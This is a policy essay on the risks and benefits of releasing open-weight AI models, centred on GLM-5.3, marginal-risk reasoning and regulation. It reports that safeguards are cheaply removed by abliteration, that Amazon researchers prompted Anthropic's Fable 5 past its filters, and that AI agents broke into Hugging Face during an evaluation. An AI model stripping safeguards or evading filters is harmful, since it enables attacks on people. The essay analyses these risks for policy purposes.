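None of these tests measures harm to real people. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, raised this objection to the alarm over the model. Lambert pointed out on 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

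How much it does so depends on how likely the public would be to hear of such an attack. Let $M$ mean that someone has used the model for a serious attack, and let $d$ be the chance that such an attack would by now have been publicly tied to the model. If nobody has reported one, the odds of $M$ become

$$\frac{P(M\mid\text{no report})}{P(\text{not }M\mid\text{no report})}=(1-d)\,\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}$$

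Suppose an observer initially gives $M$ a probability of 50%. A month in which no attack comes to light lowers that to 17% if $d$ is 0.8, but only to 47% if $d$ is 0.1. These numbers are invented, but people who assume different values of $d$ can likewise agree that no attack has come to light and still draw different conclusions.

$d$ is probably low for a downloaded model, because no provider has a record of the requests and a victim may find traces of an intrusion without learning which model, if any, helped plan it. A little over a month is also a short trial, since attackers need time to prepare and victims need time to notice.

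In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who formerly worked at Meta, cites two Anthropic reports as examples of attackers managing AI agents through the stages of a break-in. One covers what Anthropic called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The reports show that real attackers use such tools, and that keeping a model closed does not prevent this. But Anthropic could investigate these cases because the models ran on its servers. Similar activity on a private copy of an open model would be much harder to find, so counts of known incidents will tend to make open models look safer than they are.

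The lack of reported harm is still some evidence, because stripped versions of GLM-5.3 were available for most of the period and an attack that caused great damage would attract investigators. It is stronger evidence against predictions of immediate disaster than against a slow rise in ordinary crime, which is closer to Saxe's concern. Saxe argues that no single task holds criminals back, and that a private AI agent could help them with many tasks at once. Saxe made this forecast before GLM-5.3 existed. In the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe also discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders, partly by helping them fix large numbers of software flaws.

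Defenders have also used an open model during a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that the agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a security evaluation. Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 for its defence after a closed commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

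## Should models whose safeguards can be removed be released openly?

The case against publishing a capable model's weights has five premises:

1. People can remove the model's safeguards cheaply.
2. Removing them frees a capability that could do serious harm.
3. That capability adds to what people can already do by other means.
4. Nobody can undo the release.
5. The benefits of release do not outweigh the harm.

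Whether the argument succeeds depends on its last premise. The other four are reasons to expect the harm to be large. The argument has to be made separately for each model. It doesn't apply to a small translation model, for example, because that model has no dangerous abilities to unlock. So even a sound version of the argument wouldn't show that open weights are a bad idea in general.

### Cheap removal

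The premise about cost is the best supported of the five. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for $4,400, and Arditi and colleagues edited a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5.

A developer can argue that removing a model's refusals gains an attacker little if the training data was filtered well. This argument is strong for some areas of biology but weak for hacking, which draws heavily on ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues also list how well tamper-resistance techniques, including filtering, work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

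Another objection is that most people won't bother to remove safeguards. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or incentive, and that a hosting site can deter many casual wrongdoers by taking a model down. But a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stripped of its safeguards and reposted.

### What removal frees

In 2024 this premise looked weak. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US government's main study of the subject, found that no model of the time, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already offered. The study, by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), added that information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

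The point about laboratories is still persuasive, but the finding about models is out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker evidence than showing that the models would help, and most of them were closed, but nobody can now assume that models lack the capability.

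For hacking, the objection about laboratories hardly applies, because the attack itself is code. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall interviews Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, who attributes much of the danger to the software around a model. This software, called a harness, lets the model run programs and act without supervision. A downloaded model without a harness is therefore less dangerous than its test scores suggest. But anyone able to run a large model can probably also obtain or write a harness, and no provider can limit what that harness allows.

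### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do. Even a dangerous capability adds little risk if people can get the same help elsewhere.

NTIA built its 2024 study on this idea. President Biden had ordered the study in October 2023, and NTIA collected 332 public comments before it published the results in July 2024. It counted a risk or a benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

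- It is greater for powerful models with public weights than for powerful models without them.
- It is greater for these models than for smaller AI models or for other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future open models, over and above those already public.

NTIA included the last condition because no restriction can recall a model that people have already downloaded. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", to monitor the risks, and to keep the option of restricting some models later.

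A few months earlier, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had proposed a way to assess the marginal risk of deliberate misuse. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an analyst should:

1. specify the threat;
2. work out how large the risk already is without open models;
3. work out how well existing defences handle it;
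4. give evidence of what the release would add;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, from scams to biological weapons, and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They think the debate was so heated because each study covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions about the rest. Most tampering experiments still have this limitation, since an attack success rate doesn't measure what the attacker could have done without the model or how well the intended victims can defend themselves.

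For a single attacker, the idea reduces to simple arithmetic. Score the help available from each source on one scale, after allowing for its cost and the risk of getting caught. Let $r$ be the help from the newly released model, $a$ the help from closed models, $b$ the help from open models that are already public, and $c$ the help from everything else. A sensible attacker uses the best source, so the release adds

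$$\max\big(0,\; r-\max(a,b,c)\big)$$

How much an open release helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A state with its own advanced model may gain nothing from a release that helps a novice a great deal. To judge the risk, an analyst must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often defenders would stop them.

### Two test cases

Suppose that for a typical attacker $a$ is 50, $b$ is 60 and $c$ is 30. All the numbers in this example are invented.

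If a developer now publishes a model that scores 40, the release adds nothing to what attackers can do, however easily its safeguards come off, because the best existing open model already gives them more help. Blocking the release would deprive honest users of the model without protecting anyone. The main exception is a weaker model that runs on much cheaper hardware. An attacker who can't afford the hundreds of gigabytes of memory that GLM-5.2 needs has a lower $b$, and a model that runs on a home computer might raise it.

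NTIA warned against taking this reasoning too far. It argued that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, because governments and developers should manage the risks of all of them. Marginal reasoning also applies to benefits, since a weaker open model usually adds little for honest users when better ones are already available.

The second developer publishes a model that scores 80, the first public model with a particular dangerous skill. A closed model may be just as skilled, but its provider's filters limit attackers to 50. The release adds 20 points and meets all three of NTIA's conditions. The case against release is strongest here. GLM-5.3 may be the closest real example so far, given its results in hacking tests.

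The developer can reply that a rival will soon publish an equally capable model. If that would happen in six months, the release adds only six months of access to the skill. This is a serious reply, because open models do follow closed ones within months, but six months could be enough time for defenders to fix many software flaws. And if every developer acts on this reasoning, their releases together make the skill public, even though each can truthfully say it would have become public anyway.

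Small increases in risk can also add up over several releases, as Wallace and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose four releases raise the best open model's score from 60 to 65, 70, 75 and 80. Someone who accepts any increase of up to 5 points would approve all four, yet would reject a single jump from 60 to 80. The gradual increase is less bad because it gives defenders more time to adapt. But an assessor who compares each release only with the previous one will miss the total increase, so they also need a fixed starting point to measure from.

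### Closed models are bypassed too

If attackers can get around the safeguards of closed models, $a$ rises and an open release adds less. In the example, the second release would add nothing if $a$ reached 80.

Safeguards on closed models do get bypassed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that perfect resistance is probably not currently possible for any provider. Anthropic was responding to a US order of 12 June that restricted two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release.

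Press reports are broadly right that the government restricted the models because of a bypass. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirms that the Commerce Department sent the letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

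It is harder to judge how serious the bypass was, because the government had not published the order when Just Security analysed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

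This defence is an argument from marginal risk. Anthropic argued that a bypass matters little if it gives people nothing they could not get from other models, and its proposed scale for rating bypasses begins with how far they take a user beyond existing tools. Developers of open models can make the same argument when their model is no more capable than others already public.

The cases differ in how much a bypass unlocks and in how the developer can respond. Anthropic describes the Amazon technique as narrow, and no tester had found a method that unlocked Fable 5's hacking abilities in general. Abliteration, in contrast, weakens refusals across almost every subject at once. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which no developer could have imposed on copies of an open model. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. The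 government lifted its restrictions on 30 June.

Because closed models' safeguards are also imperfect, we should therefore lower our estimate of the risk an open release adds, but not to zero. The size of the reduction depends on how hard the safeguards are to bypass, how wide a range of requests a bypass works on, and how long it keeps working. If a model's provider uses weak filters and little monitoring, releasing the model openly might add little risk.

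The same episode also supports the case for open weights. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had to disable both models abruptly. Its customers lost access through no fault of their own and could do nothing about it. An organisation running its own copy of an open model can't lose access that way.

### A release is permanent

An open release is almost impossible to undo. NTIA cites the case of the French company Mistral, which published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

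Permanence is not a harm in itself, but it makes mistakes more expensive, and so makes it more worthwhile to look for them first. Let $p$ be the chance that a model would do serious harm if released, $H$ the size of the harm that could then no longer be prevented, and $d$ the chance that testing would reveal the danger. If testing delays the release at a cost $c_t$, it is worth doing when

$$p\,d\,H>c_t$$

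Suppose, for illustration, that $p=0.02$, $d=0.5$ and $H=1000$ in some common unit. Testing is then worth a delay that costs up to 10. If the same model were behind an API and the provider would notice the problem and withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, $H$ would fall to 100 and testing would be worth a delay that costs up to 1. In general, a developer who can't withdraw a release has more reason to test the model first.

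In a staged release, the developer gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems before publishing the weights. But watching people use a model through an API reveals little about how it will behave once someone has edited its weights, so the developer has to test the effects of tampering separately, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Supporters of open release can argue that other developers can still acquire a closed model's abilities by training on its answers, a practice called distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written on the company's website that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier. Keeping a model closed then delays the spread of its abilities, and that delay has little value unless defenders use it.

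Permanence also has advantages. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment done on them. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so researchers keep access to them, as do criminals. A developer who withholds a model can publish it later, but the effects of waiting may also be hard to reverse, for instance if rivals disappear and customers become dependent on one provider in the meantime.

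### What open weights are good for

Research is the benefit of open release with the clearest evidence. Studying a model's internal workings usually requires its weights, and nearly everything known about abliteration, tamper resistance and the refusal direction comes from experiments on open models. Kapoor and colleagues add that the safeguards on closed models rule out some legitimate studies. For example, one team simulating human behaviour online, including toxic messages, had to use a model without safety filters. Some research requires the training data as well as the weights, such as tracing a bias to its source.

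Privacy matters most to organisations with sensitive records. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines and adapt it to its own data without sending anything to an outside company.

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so most of the world can build on such models only if someone else shares them. People have adapted open models to minority languages and to tasks such as drafting legal documents and taking medical notes. Hall, citing a Mozilla report, writes that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

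Open release also helps defenders, as it did when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the break-in of July 2026. A closed model's safeguards can't always distinguish investigators from attackers, so they sometimes block investigators. Providers can give trusted defenders special access, but Foerster says this access is much harder to get for academics who study attacks than for those who study defence. The provider decides who qualifies, and someone whose systems are under attack may not have time to apply.

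Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers probably varies by field. A company can often fix a flaw in its software within days of finding it, and an AI model can help with both the finding and the fixing. Amodei expects defence to be much harder in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as the US vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed showed. Bengio and colleagues mention one study that also found that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity. Releasing a model may therefore do net good in cybersecurity but net harm in biology.

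The most far-reaching argument for openness is that it counters the concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues write that when a few companies control the leading models, those companies alone decide what the models may do for everyone. Many businesses also come to rely on the same few systems, so one fault can spread widely, as it did with Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws in processors that much of the world's computing depended on. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the same worry about concentration with Hall. Stoica also doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from wrongdoers elsewhere.

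Publishing weights spreads power only to a limited extent, because it doesn't provide the computers needed to run a large model or the means to train the next one. Kapoor and colleagues also note that developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, so they lack a source of improvement that closed developers have.

Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the think tank Demos, treats spreading power as a real goal but not a sufficient reason to release a model's weights. She and her co-authors argued in 2023 that the risks of some highly capable models may be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open release, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to share those benefits. Giving the weights to vetted researchers, for example, would preserve much of the scientific value. But it would do much less for hospitals and small companies, and the developer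 or a government would decide who gets access.

Most of these benefits do not require a model with dangerous skills. A model can take medical notes or translate a minority language without being able to break into a network. Where a developer can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, the best policy is to release only the useful ones, and the case for releasing the rest then depends on what benefits they would add. The arguments from defence and from power are exceptions. A defender facing an advanced attacker needs a comparably advanced model. And if open models must always stay below some level of capability, the few organisations allowed above it will hold the concentrated power that openness was supposed to prevent. When a model is the first to have a dangerous skill, this is the hardest argument for release to answer, and it grows stronger as the gap between public and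 private models widens.

### Amodei, Huang and the July letter

The dispute became public in July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of leading US models. Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signers at first, by PPC Land's count, and later more than 200, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. According to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, led the effort, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

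Huang and the other signers argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data and tools. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control the weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is itself risky, because each is a single point of failure and can go wrong in ways that outsiders can't detect.

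Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees with the letter about access, competition and control, but thinks open models potentially carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor them and can't withdraw them. Amodei argues that banning US businesses from using them would not address this risk, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate US businesses. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and limits on China's access to chips and on large-scale distillation.

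Each side partly argues against something the other did not propose. The letter's signers reject a prohibition, which Amodei also rejects. Amodei disputes that wide access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, but the signers write only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

They differ more clearly over when the evidence should come. The signers favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions, while Amodei wants testing before release to determine whether a model is too dangerous. Waiting for harm is defensible with a closed model, because the provider can respond to it, but by the time an open model causes harm, it may be too late to withdraw it. NTIA warned in 2024 that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the models in question were out. But tests before release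 can miss a danger or exaggerate one, and mistakenly withholding a model also does damage that nobody will measure.

Bengio and colleagues take no side on policy, but they write that developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, and that the tests should allow for people who will fine-tune the model and remove its protections. For models too weak to be dangerous, they think the benefits of publishing may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate.

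Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, and the signers include cloud companies, hosts of open models and businesses that want cheaper AI. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, as Bove reports, had filed for a stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. It cites critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, who say this scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

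Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denies that motive. He opposes a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from Chinese rivals, which is some evidence for his denial. Mandatory testing could still favour Anthropic, which already pays for such tests and can recover the cost from customers. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which reduces but does not remove this advantage. Commercial interest also doesn't predict every position. Google and OpenAI earn money mainly from closed models, yet OpenAI signed the letter within days of Axios grouping it with Anthropic as an opponent of open models.

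## What developers and governments can do about open weights

A developer has full control over a model until it publishes the weights. After that, nobody can stop a person with a copy from editing the model, searching for attacks on it or combining these methods. Developers and governments can therefore act before publication or focus on the other things an attacker needs, such as somewhere to download the model, computers to run it on and systems to attack.

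### Tampering tests as a condition of release

A developer can attack its own model and publish the original only if the worst version the attacks produce is acceptable. Casper and colleagues list such tests as one of five kinds of technical safeguard for open-weight models. The other four are data filtering, tamper-resistant training, staged release and methods for tracing models after release.

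Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks tried and $D(a(\theta))$ the level of dangerous ability that the model offers after attack $a$. If people can already get level $b$ elsewhere and the developer will tolerate an increase of $\delta$, it should publish only if

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} D(a(\theta))\;\le\; b+\delta$$

The formula uses the maximum because attackers will choose whichever attack works best. The set of attacks has to include combinations, since the best-defended model in *Deep Ignorance* withstood two attacks separately but failed against both together. It can't include attacks nobody has invented yet, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

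Testing takes away none of an attacker's freedoms. It shows what those freedoms would yield while the developer can still hold the model back.

At present the developer usually decides whether to run such a test and what to do about the result. Government testers can help if they get access before the weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 between its launch on 16 July 2026 and the planned release of its weights by 27 July. Testers can measure a hosted model's abilities, but they need the weights to find out what abliteration would do to it. Neither institute can force a Chinese company to hand over the weights or to wait for the results before releasing them.

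Governments could require testing by law. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety tests for every model, whatever its origin. Similarly, a Tech Policy Press article on the US government's AI risk reviews calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says that this is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

### Delayed and tiered release

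Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. In between, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying a release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

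Delaying the release of the weights withholds all three freedoms until the day of release, when they all become available at once. The developer can enforce the delay alone by keeping the files secure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

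The effect of a delay depends on how people use the time. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run outside the model, so they don't apply to a private copy. Anthropic's researchers removed most of the trained refusals by abliteration. Cornelißen (2026), in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte*, observes that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay accomplished.

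Defenders can also use the time to fix flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, as Axios reported. But organisations take time to install fixes. Suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable systems get a fix every $h$ days. After a delay of $T$ days, the share still vulnerable is

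$$2^{-T/h}$$

With $h=30$, a two-week delay leaves 72% of organisations vulnerable, and a 180-day delay leaves under 2%. The value of $h$ is invented, and the formula ignores flaws that nobody has found. Still, unless organisations install fixes much faster than this, a two-week delay protects only the quickest.

Now that the weights of GLM-5.3 are public, Z.ai can't extend the delay before their release, even if it turns out to have been too short. The model card soon showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. One user or automated system can account for many downloads, but there are clearly too many copies to trace.

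### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers can train a model to have fewer harmful abilities for attackers to exploit, which tests and delays don't do. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related text from the training data and hacking tasks from the model's reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills.

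On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures to cut its hacking skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model had scored 33%. The measures therefore removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and the released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

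One likely reason is that the removal came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of later training, so it probably still had whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its early training text. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered the text before training began. Early filtering might still have achieved less here, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming.

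The difference shrinks further when attackers can try each task repeatedly. If attempts were independent, a second attempt at each task would raise 81% to 96% and 90.5% to 99%. The real gain would be smaller, but private users can make far more than two attempts. They can also train the model on the kind of hacking tasks that Moonshot left out.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so under this standard Moonshot could still release an open model almost as capable as the best closed one. For an attacker without special access, the open model may be the stronger tool.

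Making a model worse at finding software flaws also makes it less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The European Union and California both regulate developers of the most powerful models, and both count publishing the weights as a release. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of doing so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying.

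| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Exemption for open weights | From some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk | None |
| Main safety duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of risk assessments, report critical incidents |
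| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The EU AI Act exempts open-weight providers from only some of its requirements. Article 53 normally requires providers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of their training data. Open-weight providers can skip the documentation but must still meet the copyright and training data requirements. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

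To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict use above a certain number of users. GLM-5.3 may not qualify because its licence has a similar clause, which requires companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model.

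For models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires testing that includes deliberate attacks. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, goes further and calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. A developer that publishes weights would find this much harder to satisfy than one that offers only an API.

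SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that causes over 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and must then follow that framework. The law doesn't set a level of danger above which a developer must withhold a model, and it gives nobody the power to block a release.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a version of marginal risk. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore dismiss a risk because similar information is in textbooks or on websites, but not because a rival's open model gives the same answers.

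Both laws use training computation to decide which models matter, and a capable open model can fall below the line. A common estimate of the number of operations is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large open models use only a small part of the network for each token. Take an imaginary model with 750 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its total is about $7\times10^{24}$, below the EU's line and about a fourteenth of California's. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users. SB 53 has no equivalent.

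Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 does much about people who strip safeguards. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation, and abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that. SB 53 covers only those who themselves used enough computation to train a frontier model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, it can make the provider take down the official download page, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

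### Export controls

Export controls require a licence before someone sends a listed item or technology to foreigners. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended them to some closed models' weights but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. An article in Tech Policy Press attributes the exclusion to the difficulty of containing a model once it is public. According to the same article, the US government does not currently enforce the licensing requirement for closed weights.

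Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at points in the supply chain where a government can still stop something. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic targeted such a point, because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. Even so, Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

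A government can stop an open-weight release only before the weights are published, and only if it has authority over the developer. A US licensing rule could stop an American company from publishing a model, but not a Chinese company such as Z.ai or Moonshot. The US could slow Chinese developers indirectly by limiting their access to advanced chips, but this would affect only future models.

Requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. In earlier disputes over export licences, some US courts extended free-speech protection to encryption source code. Unlike source code, which people write and read, weights come from a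 training program, and hardly anyone can read meaning in them.

*Blanket Bans on Software Exports*, an earlier article in Just Security, raises two practical objections to export controls. To comply, a developer would have to check who each user is, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse.

China could do more than the United States about the leading open models, because its companies make most of them. In October 2026 it proposed its own export controls, AsiaOne reported. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. The final rules could stop a release like GLM-5.3 before the weights come out if they cover general-purpose models with these capabilities, but they will barely affect open weights if they cover only specialised hacking tools.

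### Restrictions on using Chinese models

The US debate has focused on who may use Chinese models. In early July 2026, Engadget's *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) relayed a report that the government wanted to limit companies' use of them. Two weeks later, officials were considering ways to discourage their use without a ban, such as security warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology.

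A ban on Chinese open-weight models would be hard to enforce against individuals. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that downloadable weights could make enforcement nearly impossible. Large companies are easier to police because they have auditors, contracts and a reputation to protect, so a ban might reduce their dependence on Chinese suppliers or their exposure to hidden flaws in a model. But as Amodei argued in July, it would not stop the people likely to misuse the models.

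By September, proposals included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Making hosts liable would reduce misuse more than banning businesses from using the models, because it would push American hosts to drop the models or monitor their customers. Attackers could still use foreign hosts or their own machines.

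The latest reported plan is milder. On 18 November, Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would include Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim is to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the government. Disclosure would do even less than a ban to prevent misuse.

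### Rewards for safer open models

Governments can also offer developers money or legal protection to release open models on better terms. Leading US labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose that any lab claiming this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

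The trade would give attackers more open models to use. Whether it improves safety depends on which models the new ones replace. Businesses that switch from a Chinese model to an equally capable American one that outsiders have tested may get a more secure product, but attackers can still download the Chinese model or remove the American one's safeguards. The evaluation would reduce misuse only if it tested the model after tampering and could stop a dangerous release. A release schedule makes stopping a release harder, because withholding a model that failed the test would break a promise to customers.

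Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on an advance market commitment. It would set performance and safety criteria and promise to pay a fixed amount to any American developer once its open model met them. Hedlin would also have agencies prefer secure American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and would encourage closed labs to sell open labs the right to train on the closed models' outputs.

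Hedlin argues that American labs are well placed to invent ways of removing dangerous abilities and making safeguards harder to strip, and that they could share these methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Open frontier models of its own would also make the United States more credible in proposing common rules, because it would be accepting the same limits.

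The payment could support research that the market neglects, but the safety criteria would be hard to write. If they required a model to withstand determined tampering, probably nobody could collect the money today. A high refusal rate alone would be too weak a requirement, because the government would be paying for safeguards that an attacker can remove in an afternoon. Criteria based on what the model can do after tampering would be better and would favour developers who filter their training data.

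Selling training rights also carries a risk, because Kaunismaa and colleagues found that even a closed model's harmless answers can pass on dangerous abilities. A licensed open lab would therefore need to test for abilities that the closed lab's safeguards were meant to withhold.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and targets

Once the weights are public, other companies still control some of what attackers use. Two groups that oppose relying on export controls or chip restrictions want policy to focus on those companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, suggests focusing on cloud services, APIs, identity checks and monitoring tools.

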